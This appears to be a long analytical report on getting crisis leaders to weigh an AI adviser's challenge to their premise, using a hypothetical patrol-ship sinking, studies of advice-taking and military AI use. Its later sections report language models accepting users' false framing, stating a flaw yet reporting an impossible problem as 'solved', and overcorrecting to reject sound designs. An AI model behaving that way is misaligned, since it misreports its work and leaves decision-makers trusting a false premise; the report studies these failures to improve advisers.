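# Getting Leaders to Weigh an AI Adviser's Challenge to Their Premise in a Fast-Moving Crisis

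## What it means for an AI adviser to dispute a premise

In a crisis, a premise is the account of the situation that leaders take for granted when they choose a response, such as that a neighbour has attacked or that a reactor is leaking. Leaders usually settle on this account early, on thin evidence, and spend the rest of their time deciding how to respond. A premise challenge is a message that the account may be false, with the evidence and at least one rival account. Staff officers, intelligence analysts and dissenting ministers have long delivered such messages, and software can now produce them too.

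An AI adviser here is a decision-support system that gives assessments or recommendations, which a person may accept or reject. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, imagined one with a seat at the US National Security Council and took a group of technology and regional experts through a hypothetical Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They concluded that an AI system could challenge leaders' underlying assumptions and break up groupthink. They also saw that it could worsen groupthink if everyone in the room drifted towards its view. One of their experts compared its presence to having Henry Kissinger at the table. Besides listening, then, leaders have to change their minds when the challenge is sound and hold firm when it is wrong, usually without knowing which it is.

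### The patrol ship

In a hypothetical case, a navy loses contact with a patrol ship in waters where a rival's submarines operate, and a nearby trawler reports an explosion. The head of government convenes a crisis cell, a small group of ministers, officers and officials, which has 40 minutes to decide how to respond. Within five minutes, everyone is talking about "the attack". The AI adviser, which has access to the ship's telemetry and maintenance records, then displays a message saying that the evidence fits an accident on board.

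A disagreement over the premise goes deeper than one over a fact or an option. If the cell's log puts the ship's last signal at 02:14 and the adviser's record puts it at 02:41, they disagree over a fact. Somebody checks, finds which time is wrong, and the meeting moves on. If the cell leans towards striking a submarine base and the adviser recommends naval escorts for the remaining ships, they disagree over an option, which is the kind of argument the cell met to have. Both sides still assume that the rival sank the ship. A disagreement over the premise removes that assumption, and with it the reason for the strike and much of the reason for the escorts.

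New evidence can turn a clerical correction into a challenge to the premise. If the trawler's crew heard the explosion at 02:15, correcting the time of the ship's last signal to 02:41 means that the ship was still transmitting 26 minutes after the supposed torpedo hit.

Leaders find a disputed premise harder to accept than a disputed fact or option because other people have already acted on it. By the time the message appears, the fleet commander has sent two frigates to sea, the foreign minister has phoned three allies, and a spokesman has used the word "attack" on television. Choosing escorts over a strike would not require reversing any of this. Accepting that the ship may have exploded on its own would mean withdrawing orders, calling the allies back and correcting the spokesman. Chivvis and Kavanagh presented their experts with a fake video of Taiwan's president under arrest, and concluded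 that public demands for a tough response might have grown too strong to stop even after officials had exposed such a fake. A leader who privately abandons a premise can therefore still have very little room to act on the change.

The premise also affects how leaders read the evidence that might correct it. A rival's silence looks like guilt if leaders assume it attacked the ship, but like ignorance if they assume the ship had an accident. Leaders are inclined to assume an attack rather than an accident before anyone has looked at the telemetry. Chivvis and Kavanagh cite the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that people tend to see others' actions as more centralised, coordinated and intentional than they are.

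### Updating without reversing

Updating means changing how probable one thinks the premise is, which may or may not change the decision. People in a crisis cell easily confuse updating with changing the decision and hear "this may have been an accident" as "call everything off", which makes the message much easier to reject.

The arithmetic comes from Bayes' rule, which is simplest in odds. Take the odds on the premise before the new evidence and multiply them by the likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence would be if the premise were true, divided by how probable it would be if the premise were false. Say the leader is 90% sure of an attack, which is odds of 9:1. The adviser then reports that a fire alarm went off in the engine room eleven minutes before the ship fell silent. Suppose that such an alarm would precede 40% of accidental losses and, because alarms also go off for trivial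 reasons, 10% of losses to attack. The evidence is four times likelier under an accident, so:

9/1 × 1/4 = 9/4

Odds of 9:4 are a probability of 9/13, or about 69%. A leader who has fully accounted for the evidence still thinks an attack is more likely than not.

The drop from 90% to 69% changes a decision only if it crosses the leader's threshold for acting. A leader who would order a retaliatory strike only above 85%, but would keep the fleet on alert at anything above 30%, should now hold off on the strike and keep the alert. A second leader, who would strike at anything above 60%, still goes ahead despite having lowered their confidence just as much. An observer who saw only the two decisions would wrongly conclude that the second leader had ignored the adviser.

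The effect also depends on the leader's initial confidence. The same fire alarm should lower a leader's confidence from 99% only to 96%, but from 60% to 27%. A second, independent piece of evidence of equal strength would lower the 69% to 36%. A sailor's text message about the same fire would not be independent, and counting it at full weight would lower the leader's confidence too far. The ratio of four is the least certain number in the calculation, because nobody has records of enough comparable sinkings to estimate the 40% and the 10% reliably. If the ratio were two, the leader's confidence should fall only to 82% instead of 69%.

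### How far a leader moves

Researchers who study advice have a standard measure of movement, the weight of advice. It is the distance a person moves towards the advice, divided by the distance between the person's first view and the advice:

weight of advice = (final view − first view) / (advice − first view)

If the leader puts the chance of an attack at 90%, the adviser puts it at 30%, and the leader then moves to 72%, the leader has moved 18 of a possible 60 points and so given the advice a weight of 0.3. The weight ranges from 0, when the leader ignores the advice, to 1, when the leader adopts it fully. In laboratory experiments with numerical estimates, people typically move between a third and two-fifths of the way toward the advice. They would do best to move halfway if they and the adviser were equally accurate and made independent errors.

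A leader can give an adviser's view a low weight without being stubborn, as the patrol ship example shows. The leader who moved from 90% to 69% did exactly what the evidence required, and that move scores 0.35. Someone who started at 63% and updated on the same fire alarm would end up at the adviser's 30%. The leader and the adviser therefore agree on how strong the alarm is as evidence and differ only in where they started. A weight of 1 would mean that the leader had also adopted the adviser's starting point, perhaps for no good reason.

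The measure has other limitations. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants received advice from two kinds of AI system and from a human expert, and the weights they gave the three sources did not differ significantly. The largest gap was 0.056, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest real difference. The comparison excluded rounds in which the advice was within five units of the participant's first estimate, and it set ratios below 0 to 0 and ratios above 1 to 1. Setting negative ratios to 0 is common, but it hides movement away from the advice, which matters in a crisis. A leader who is annoyed by the challenge and goes from 90% to 95% confident in the premise gets the same score as one who never read it. Averages can also hide differences between people. A mean weight of 0.4 could come from a group in which everyone compromises, or from one in which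 four people in ten adopt the advice completely and six don't change their estimates at all.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the two errors that worry militaries most. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. In an error of omission, people fail to act because the system raised no alert. The cell would have made this error if the AI adviser had displayed nothing and the cell had taken the blank screen as confirmation of an attack. In an error of commission, people act on wrong guidance, as the leader would if the accident message were wrong and he or she recalled the frigates while a submarine lined up on a second ship. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, and it can persist even when people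 have evidence that the machine is the more reliable source.

Anchoring is staying too close to the first figure, plan or explanation one has met. It can happen whether or not the advice comes from a machine, but to an observer it can look just like algorithm aversion. A leader who stays at 90% may distrust the software, or may be stuck on the word everyone was using in minute five. A trusted officer who delivers the same finding may persuade a leader who distrusts the software, but will probably fare no better with one who is anchored. Experimenters can separate the two causes by giving some people the advice from an algorithm and others the advice from a human analyst, as Kahn and colleagues did.

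The goal is calibrated reliance, which means accepting advice when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) measures these separately. One score is how often people who began with a wrong answer correct it after sound advice, and the other is how often people who began with a right answer keep it despite bad advice. Someone who always follows the AI would get a perfect first score but zero on the second. In a trial with only sound challenges, blind deference would therefore look like excellent judgement.

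An AI adviser that agrees with a mistaken premise does active harm, because its agreement feels like a second opinion to the crisis cell. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI estimate. They relied more on the AI when its estimate was close to their own earlier one, including when both were wrong.

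### What a deadline does to the search for evidence

The psychologists Kruglanski and Webster (1996), in *Motivated closing of the mind*, describe "seizing", the urge to reach an answer as soon as possible, and "freezing", the urge to keep it. Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, had earlier proposed that time pressure makes people less aware of rival explanations.

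The nearest thing to a test comes from police work. In *The effects of subjective time pressure and individual differences on hypotheses generation*, Alison, Doran and colleagues (2013) gave 76 officers a simulated rape investigation and told 35 of them that they would have less time than their colleagues, though all had the same amount. The officers who thought they had less time generated fewer hypotheses, and experience did not reduce the effect. An experiment by Ask and Granhag, cited by Rosbach and colleagues, is even closer to the patrol ship case. Criminal investigators formed a view of a homicide suspect and then read a witness statement that either supported or contradicted it. Those with enough time adjusted their view to fit the statement, while those under time pressure kept their original view.

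In laboratory research, participants in *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions from Description* also sampled less information when time was short. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, tracked students' eyes and found that they looked at the options less often and for less time under time pressure. The wording of the options also influenced their choices more. The students had one second per choice, far less than 40 minutes.

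The effect of a deadline on how people use a machine's advice is much less settled. Under time pressure, the pathologists relied on the AI more, but their tendency to favour advice that agreed with them weakened. In Haduong and Smith's study, crowdworkers had 30 seconds to judge whether a hotel review was genuine. When the AI's advice came with a written explanation, they were worse both at accepting correct advice and at resisting wrong advice, though the fuller statistical model supported only the second effect. Even the textbook claim that haste strengthens numerical anchoring is in doubt, since four later studies with 898 participants in total could not confirm it.

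Advice can also lead people to settle a question too soon, even without a deadline. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice suspended judgement less often and felt more confident, while their share of correct answers fell by about 18 percentage points. Suspending judgement is often right early in a crisis, such as ten minutes after a ship disappears.

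### Where militaries use AI decision support in late 2026

Several armed forces now routinely use AI decision support. The best-known system is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which merges intelligence and sensor data for commanders and speeds up targeting. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes Pentagon officials who say it had more than 100,000 users in September, up from about 50,000 in January, and who credit it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war against Iran. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October. NATO's version reached initial operating capability this year and is open to everyone in Allied Command Operations, according to Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, although the colonel in charge complains of mid-ranking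 officers who prefer to keep using PowerPoint. Ruitenberg (2026), in *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*, describes Berthier, a language model the French Army developed for its staff officers. Kahn and colleagues also cite Israel's targeting systems in Gaza and Ukraine's battlefield data systems. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that testing has not kept up, and point to a Pentagon requirement to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. Most of these systems find targets, merge data or move information up the chain faster, which is different from telling a head of government that there may have been no attack.

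### What the evidence can show about heads of government

Heads of government do not sit for experiments, so everything known about how they might react comes from substitutes.

Intelligence analysis comes closest in subject, since analysts ask whether an account of events is true. Dhami, Belton and colleagues, in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, tested a technique that sets rival hypotheses against items of evidence in a grid. Among 161 participants, the usual layout, with hypotheses in columns, did not reduce confirmation bias, but a layout with hypotheses in rows did. Such studies can show whether a method improves judgement in a test, but not what happens when the person judging has already acted, for example by sending frigates to sea.

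Hospitals are the best source of evidence on how repeated interruptions affect attention, because doctors there receive enormous numbers of alerts while making decisions with real stakes, and records show how often they override them. But a typical alert flags a problem with a dose or a drug, and a doctor who accepts it changes only one prescription. A leader who accepts a challenge to a premise may have to take back what they have already told allies.

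Experiments with military personnel study people in the relevant profession, but not at the rank of leaders who would make decisions in a crisis. Kahn and colleagues surveyed 236 West Point cadets, volunteers who took a median of 12 minutes, and found that their trust in algorithms was better calibrated than that of comparable members of the public. This is encouraging about future officers, though the comparison cannot prove that their training made the difference. The task was to identify a target, so any disagreement with the algorithm was over a fact.

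Wargames and workshops can have a group consider a disputed premise under a deadline, and only they can show how a challenge passes between people in different official roles. But their samples are small, and the players know that nobody will die. A workshop like Chivvis and Kavanagh's records what experts think would happen, which is weaker evidence than what leaders do.

Most of this evidence concerns disagreements narrower than a dispute over a premise. If commitments make a premise hard to give up, acceptance rates from these narrower cases probably overstate how readily a leader would accept that the ship had an accident. But the rates might instead understate it, because a head of government has staff who can check the telemetry and has far more to lose from a mistaken war than a crowdworker has from a misjudged hotel review. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

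## How often people change their answer when a machine contradicts them

Anyone designing a premise challenge needs a baseline for how often people change their answer when a machine simply tells them they are wrong. The most detailed figures for future officers come from an experiment that asked whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, a much smaller question than who sank a ship. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the original experiment, run in 2022 with 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with the 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 of the original participants, all of whom had attended university and were 25 or younger.

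### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Participants first learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and found out immediately whether they were right. They then completed ten test rounds, five easier and five harder, with either 10 or 7 seconds to answer and part of the aircraft hidden. In the harder rounds, one of the three features could be completely hidden, so nobody could be sure of the answer.

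After each participant's first answer, a teammate offered an identification. Participants read that this teammate was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that it had either "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or was still in testing. They then saw their first answer again and could keep it or switch. In about one in nine rounds, the teammate gave no advice and the first answer was final.

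The researchers also decided at random whether the advice was right, so "well-tested" and untested advisers were both right half the time. Wrong advice contradicted people whose first answer was right, and right advice contradicted people whose first answer was wrong. Each kind of advice came up half the time, so people were contradicted in about half of the rounds, however good they were at the task.

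The 9,000 adults switched answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. If people rarely drop an answer the adviser has just confirmed, nearly all of those switches followed a contradiction, and the adults switched after as many as 46% of contradictions. But they had little reason to keep their first answers. In practice, with no time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct out of 5, and tossing a coin would have averaged 2.5.

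People who did better on the practice aircraft switched their answers less often. With AI advice, those who got every practice aircraft wrong switched in over 25% of rounds, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. Harder rounds raised switching by three or four percentage points, and the "well-tested" label raised it by less than two. The human adviser was more persuasive than the AI when both were labeled well-tested, but less persuasive when both were still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suspect that people are more forgiving of an unfinished algorithm than of an analyst who is still being trained.

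People with a modest background in AI were the most likely to switch their answers after AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and use of it into one index, and estimated that people at the bottom switched 20% of the time, those with a modest background 25%, and those at the top 16%. They liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate what they know.

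### Cadets against civilians

The cadets switched about half as often as the young civilians. The table gives the share of rounds in which each group switched. The last row covers only the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
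| Adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |

The cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, and whether it was labelled a person or a machine made no significant difference. Neither label had a significant effect on the civilians. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' pattern as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it is sensible to give more credit to an adviser with a test record. In this experiment, though, doing so could not have made anyone more accurate, because the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A crisis cell would need to know that an adviser described as well tested really had been.

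The last row understates how often wrong advice misled people, because its denominator includes every easier round with AI advice, even the half in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice, and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time, still less than half the civilians' rate of 18.2%.

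The overall rates are less clear because the paper gives two sets of figures and doesn't explain the difference. The switching rate is 14% for the cadets and 23% for the civilians in its summary tables, but 6.5% and 11.6% in its text. The 23% matches the figure for all 9,000 adults in the earlier experiment, so the tables probably use the original measure and the text a narrower one. The cadets switched less than the civilians in both sets, but when contradicted they switched about 28% of the time based on the tables and 13% based on the text.

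Several differences between the groups could explain part of the gap. The cadets were better at the task, with 77% right in practice against 52% for the civilians, and people who can recognise the aircraft have less use for advice. But the gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, which suggests that skill is not the whole explanation. The cadets were also all at an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries, and 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the civilians.

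The surveys were also three years apart, and chatbots built on large language models became commonplace in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft takes no knowledge of technology and that the average person still knows little about AI. The first point is fair, but the second fits poorly with the earlier finding that experience with AI changes how often people switch. Kahn and colleagues also accept that the cadets' higher scores on the AI index partly reflect the later date. Adjusting for the index may not fully solve the problem, because one of its questions is whether the person has used a chatbot for advice or customer support, and a "yes" meant something different in 2025 than in 2022. A civilian sample from 2025 would have resolved this.

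Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), credits the cadets' education, but the experiment did not vary education. Horowitz also told the outlet that the cadets' education was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

### What the 44% figure counts

Kahn and colleagues report "algorithm aversion", which they define as rejecting correct advice, in 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the civilians'. They conclude that both groups were more inclined to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice. The counts rule out reading the 44.4% as the share of sound corrections that cadets rejected.

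The cadets' percentages seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the first answer, although the researchers describe an analysis of rounds in which it contradicted that answer. The percentages are out of 516 rounds, which is almost exactly the number of easier rounds with any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 0.44 ≈ 519). Contradictions alone would come to about 260. The civilians' 1,592 rounds fit the same pattern. Because the researchers define following the advice as switching to it, a cadet who correctly called an aircraft friendly, saw that the AI agreed and kept the answer seems to have been counted as rejecting correct advice.

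A second check also indicates that the 229 rounds in which the cadets "rejected" the advice weren't all refusals to accept a correction. The advice was right in about half of the 516 rounds, or about 258. If all 229 rejections had been refusals to accept a correction, the cadets would have ended up wrong in 89% of the rounds in which the AI gave them the right answer. They got 77% right unaided, so they can't have done that badly with help.

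We can only estimate the real rejection rate. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate under time pressure as in practice, the AI confirmed about 199 of the 258 answers and corrected the other 59. On that assumption, 199 of the 229 "rejections" were agreement, so the cadets rejected about 30 of the 59 corrections, or about half. The estimate depends heavily on the accuracy of the first answers. If 70% were right, the cadets rejected 63% of corrections, and if 85% were right, only 25%. The published 44% may be close to the true rate, but only by coincidence. The claim that aversion was more common than automation bias has the same flaw, because every correct answer that the AI confirmed counted towards aversion.

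### Rates from experiments that isolate disagreement

Other researchers have counted only the cases in which the machine disagreed. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted whether university students would drop out, saw an AI's prediction, and could then change their answer. They switched 42.9% of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.68% of the time when it agreed. An average over all rounds therefore depends mostly on how often the AI disagrees.

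*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest estimate, pooling ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions on matters such as skin cancer, deepfakes and whether a defendant would be rearrested. When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% of cases where it was wrong. They could therefore tell good contradictions from bad ones to some extent, but they mostly kept their first answer.

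This stubbornness made people less accurate. In the pooled data, the AI was right in about 62% of disagreements, so people would have been right 62% of the time if they had always given way and 38% if they never had. They chose when to give way and were right in about 52%. This does not mean a head of government should always give way, because these systems had a known record on thousands of similar cases, and no adviser has such a record on the sinking of patrol ships.

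People can also give way far too easily. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants saw eight images in quick succession, each for about two-thirds of a second and each with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and its opinions were random. When it disagreed, the 135 participants in a laboratory reversed their answer 58.3% of the time, and the 423 online did so 67.3% of the time. In the laboratory, 72.1% of first answers were right, but only 53.8% of final answers were right when the robot had disagreed.

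Confidence explains at least some of the spread. In Holbrook and colleagues' task, people could not look at the evidence again, and their average confidence in their first answer was only about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. In the laboratory, those who reversed their answer after the robot disagreed had started at 49, while those who kept it had started at 66. In the aircraft experiments, people with better practice scores switched less, which fits this explanation. If the pattern carries over, a leader who is 90% sure of an attack will change their mind less often than most of these averages suggest, whether or not the challenge is sound.

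Military experience may also make people less willing to follow a machine's advice when lives are at stake. A study of 2,015 Israeli personnel that Schneier (2026) quotes in *AI for Military Support* found algorithm aversion rather than automation bias in targeting decisions.

### What senior officers say they would trust

War college students are much closer than cadets to serving in a crisis cell, because the US military draws its generals and admirals from among them. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The survey used a conjoint experiment, in which people rate a series of descriptions whose features vary randomly and independently, so the researcher can estimate how much each feature contributes to the rating.

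The officers read descriptions of a large war in which US Army forces adopt a new AI-enabled technology against an equally strong adversary. The descriptions varied in nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, the civilian deaths it caused and the soldiers it saved. The officers rated nine descriptions on a five-point scale from strong distrust to strong trust, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

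Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect. Technologies with the highest death toll scored 0.31 lower than those that killed at most two civilians, or about 1.2 points lower on the original five-point scale. Fully autonomous technologies scored 0.09 lower than those over which humans kept some control. Scores were 0.11 higher for maximum precision than for moderate precision, 0.09 higher with international regulation than without it, and 0.07 higher for intelligence collection than for strikes. A high contribution to the mission raised scores by only 0.05 over a medium one. Whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space made no clear difference, nor did whether China and Russia had adopted it too.

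An AI adviser that disputes a premise would score well on some of these features, because it leaves the decision to people and its job is closer to intelligence collection than to a strike. But the officers rated a technology they had only read about, and no machine contradicted them. Lushenko also acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety or lack of sleep of a real crisis, and in Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* he cautions that the sample does not represent the US military, or even the Army and Navy.

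Stated trust is a poor guide to whether people will switch their answer. The West Point cadets scored slightly higher than the civilians on a questionnaire about trust in AI (0.61 against 0.59) but switched about half as often. The officers' ratings are better evidence of which systems they would agree to use than of what they would do when one contradicted them.

### From an aircraft to a premise

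In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and acted on the premise that the aircraft was hostile. The experiments reproduce part of that situation. A person makes a quick judgement about hostility, a machine disagrees, and the person has the final say.

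These experiments leave out most of what makes a premise hard to give up. Participants had a guide to the three features, and in the easier rounds they could use it to work out who was right. A crisis cell has no such guide to what a torpedo attack looks like in a ship's telemetry. The experiments also allowed only two answers, so "not an enemy" meant "friendly". If the patrol ship was not attacked, it may have had an engine fire, struck a mine left from an old war or lost its radio. A leader may keep believing in the attack because nobody has offered a definite alternative.

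The adviser in the aircraft experiments gave no reasons either. Participants saw an identification and a line about testing, whereas a premise challenge comes with evidence, which might make it more persuasive or give the cell more to argue with. Switching was also easy, because the cadets answered alone and nobody had acted on the first answer in the few seconds before the second. Kahn and colleagues also note that they could not measure errors of omission, such as taking an adviser's silence as confirmation, because participants could correct a first answer only if advice arrived.

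The count of switches also leaves out people who become less sure but keep their answer. Holbrook and colleagues asked for confidence before and after the robot gave its opinion. Among people who kept their answer when the robot disagreed, confidence fell by 9 points in the laboratory and 8 online. The aircraft experiments recorded only the answer, so a leader who went from 90% to 69% sure of an attack would still have answered "attack" and been counted as unmoved by the advice.

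## Getting the system to find and state the disputed premise

In the aircraft experiments, the researchers decided when the adviser would disagree. An AI adviser in a crisis cell has to come up with the disagreement itself, usually while answering people who have already decided what happened. If a minister types "give us three responses to the attack", the easiest reply is a list of three, which leaves the cell's premise unchallenged.

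### Why models go along with the user's account

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) traces it largely to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this stage of training, people rate a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. People tend to prefer answers that confirm their beliefs, so the training rewards agreement.

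In a crisis, the most dangerous form of sycophancy is probably framing sycophancy, which *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) defines as accepting the user's characterisation of a situation rather than challenging it. It is easy to miss because a model can do it without flattering anyone or giving an opinion. *ELEPHANT* (2025) tested eight models on requests for advice and found that they accepted the user's framing in 90% of responses. Some of those framings were presumably sound, so 90% is not an error rate, but it shows how rarely the models challenged one.

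A model can also draw only on its training data, the prompt, and any connected files. An adviser without access to the patrol ship's maintenance records can't report a fuel leak, however willing it is to disagree.

### How often models correct a false premise

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) turned each of about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into five queries, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for a report with citations supporting the claim. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of the false claims. When the query demanded a supporting report, they failed on 37% to 70%. A leader's request such as "Give us three responses to the attack" is much closer to that demand than to a neutral question.

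Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 percentage points, and it made the models less likely to give a neutral answer. The researchers also read 240 responses in which two of the models supported a false claim, and found uncertainty expressed in the reasoning behind 57% of them. A leader who saw only the final answer would not have known about that uncertainty.

Those were 2025 models, and some newer ones do much better. Arena, a site that ranks AI models, reports results from BullshitBench, a set of 100 questions that use real terminology but make no sense. Models clearly rejected between 2% and 91% of the questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o rejected 12% and its later GPT-5.4 rejected 48%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, but it was one of the three models that graded the answers, so its score deserves some caution. Giving models more time to reason did not reliably help,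 and in several families it made them worse. The benchmark also doesn't test plausible premises such as "a submarine sank our ship," which makes sense and may be true.

Ozturk Birim and colleagues tested something closer to a leader's situation. They planted a flawed premise in each of three business scenarios and gave them to Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model DeepSeek 3.2. Of the 12 responses, six explicitly challenged the premise, one noted the problem but tried to comply anyway, and five accepted it. Claude challenged all three premises and DeepSeek accepted all three, but with only one scenario for each kind of flaw, these results can't rank the models. Three of the four models refused to invent the cause of an incident for a customer report, while only Claude objected when a scenario defined "broad market adoption" of a global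 product as 100 users in the first month. A mistaken premise in a crisis is more like that definition, since nothing about it is shocking.

A model's average score may also be a poor guide to how it would handle a missing ship. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical questions, found that sycophancy varied more from question to question than from model to model. The rate was 16.6% for questions about epidemiology and risk factors and between 1.8% and 5.5% for other categories. The user's stated role also changed the rate, which is a reason to test an adviser with prompts from a minister as well as an analyst.

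Militaries that want a model small enough to run without a network connection need to be especially careful. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a small model that runs on the user's own device and found that it made up answers to 69% of 110 questions with a false premise. The model wrongly refused only 0.7% of answerable questions, so users would have seen almost no sign of the problem in ordinary use.

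### Asking about the premise separately

A model can notice a flaw in a premise and still proceed as if there were none. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models on 30 mechanics problems that described physically impossible situations. Each reply had to end with a status of "solved" or "cannot solve". The number of problems a model rejected ranged from 2 to all 30. Three recent Anthropic models failed to reject a problem 12 times in total, and all 12 replies stated the flaw. In 11 of them, the model then answered a corrected version of the problem and reported the original as "solved". An AI adviser would do the same if it listed three ways to retaliate and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that the telemetry fits an accident.

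Skill at solving ordinary problems did not guarantee that a model would reject impossible ones. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 ordinary problems and rejected 28 of the 30 impossible ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected only 7.

In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) used steel beams loaded beyond collapse and turbine disks spun beyond their burst speed. When they asked Claude Opus 5 for a full set of answers, it accepted 21 of 40 impossible designs. They then asked only whether the load or speed was possible, and it rejected all 40 and none of the sound designs. Gemini 3.8 Flash also rejected every impossible beam when asked this way, including those it had accepted in full answers.

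The best models now hardly need the separate question on problems like these. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs in an ordinary request, with no false alarms, and GPT-6-Astra rejected 69. But a model can calculate the load at which a beam collapses, whereas no formula gives the chance that a submarine sank a ship. A separate question helps only if the model can judge the premise. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) asked models directly whether real questions from Reddit rested on a false assumption. Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old model, gave sound questions an average soundness score of 0.93 and flawed ones 0.84, so its scores would be a poor basis for interrupting a crisis meeting.

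Telling a model not to be sycophantic doesn't work well. *SWAY* (2026) found that this instruction helped least when the user was most committed to a claim, which is when a crisis cell would need it most. A fixed sequence of questions worked much better. The model answered, in order, under the user's assumption, under the opposite assumption, from general knowledge, and while ignoring the assumption, before giving a final answer. This brought sycophancy close to zero in most models, although Claude Haiku overcorrected and leaned against the user.

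Overcorrection could be as harmful as agreement. Yang and Wang tried a prompt that awarded one point for a right answer and deducted nine for a wrong one, and it led Claude Haiku 5.5 to reject 16 of 20 sound beams. Any change that makes an adviser challenge more premises therefore has to be tested on true premises as well as false ones.

For the patrol ship, the adviser could run a separate query whenever the cell's account of events changes. It would estimate how probable an attack is and look for other explanations of the evidence, once starting from the assumption of an attack and once from the assumption of no attack. The adviser would need to give its answer before listing any options, so that the cell couldn't take the options as agreement with the premise.

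### Taiwan and the artillery tables

Two American military exercises show how much depends on what the system has in its files and what people ask it. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe an exercise on 1 July 2025 in which Army strategists on a basic course drafted US policy after a Chinese cyber-attack, with help from Scale AI's Donovan system. The students' proposals left out Taiwan, which neither the scenario nor their papers mentioned, and Donovan did not bring it up. The lead facilitator noticed the gap and remarked that student proposals had been failing to address Taiwan ever since it faded from the news.

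The exercise doesn't support Wilcox and Metcalf's broad conclusion that generative AI cannot reason about situations without precedent, and that no amount of prompting will overcome this. Taiwan's place in any crisis with China has plenty of precedent in the text that language models learn from, so a likelier explanation is that Donovan answered the questions the students asked. Wilcox and Metcalf do not report anyone asking it what the proposals had left out. They accept that their evidence is anecdotal, and they identify the model behind Donovan as GPT-4o only for another game, on 18 July. If this exercise used the same model, it relied on one that rejected just 12% of Arena's nonsense questions.

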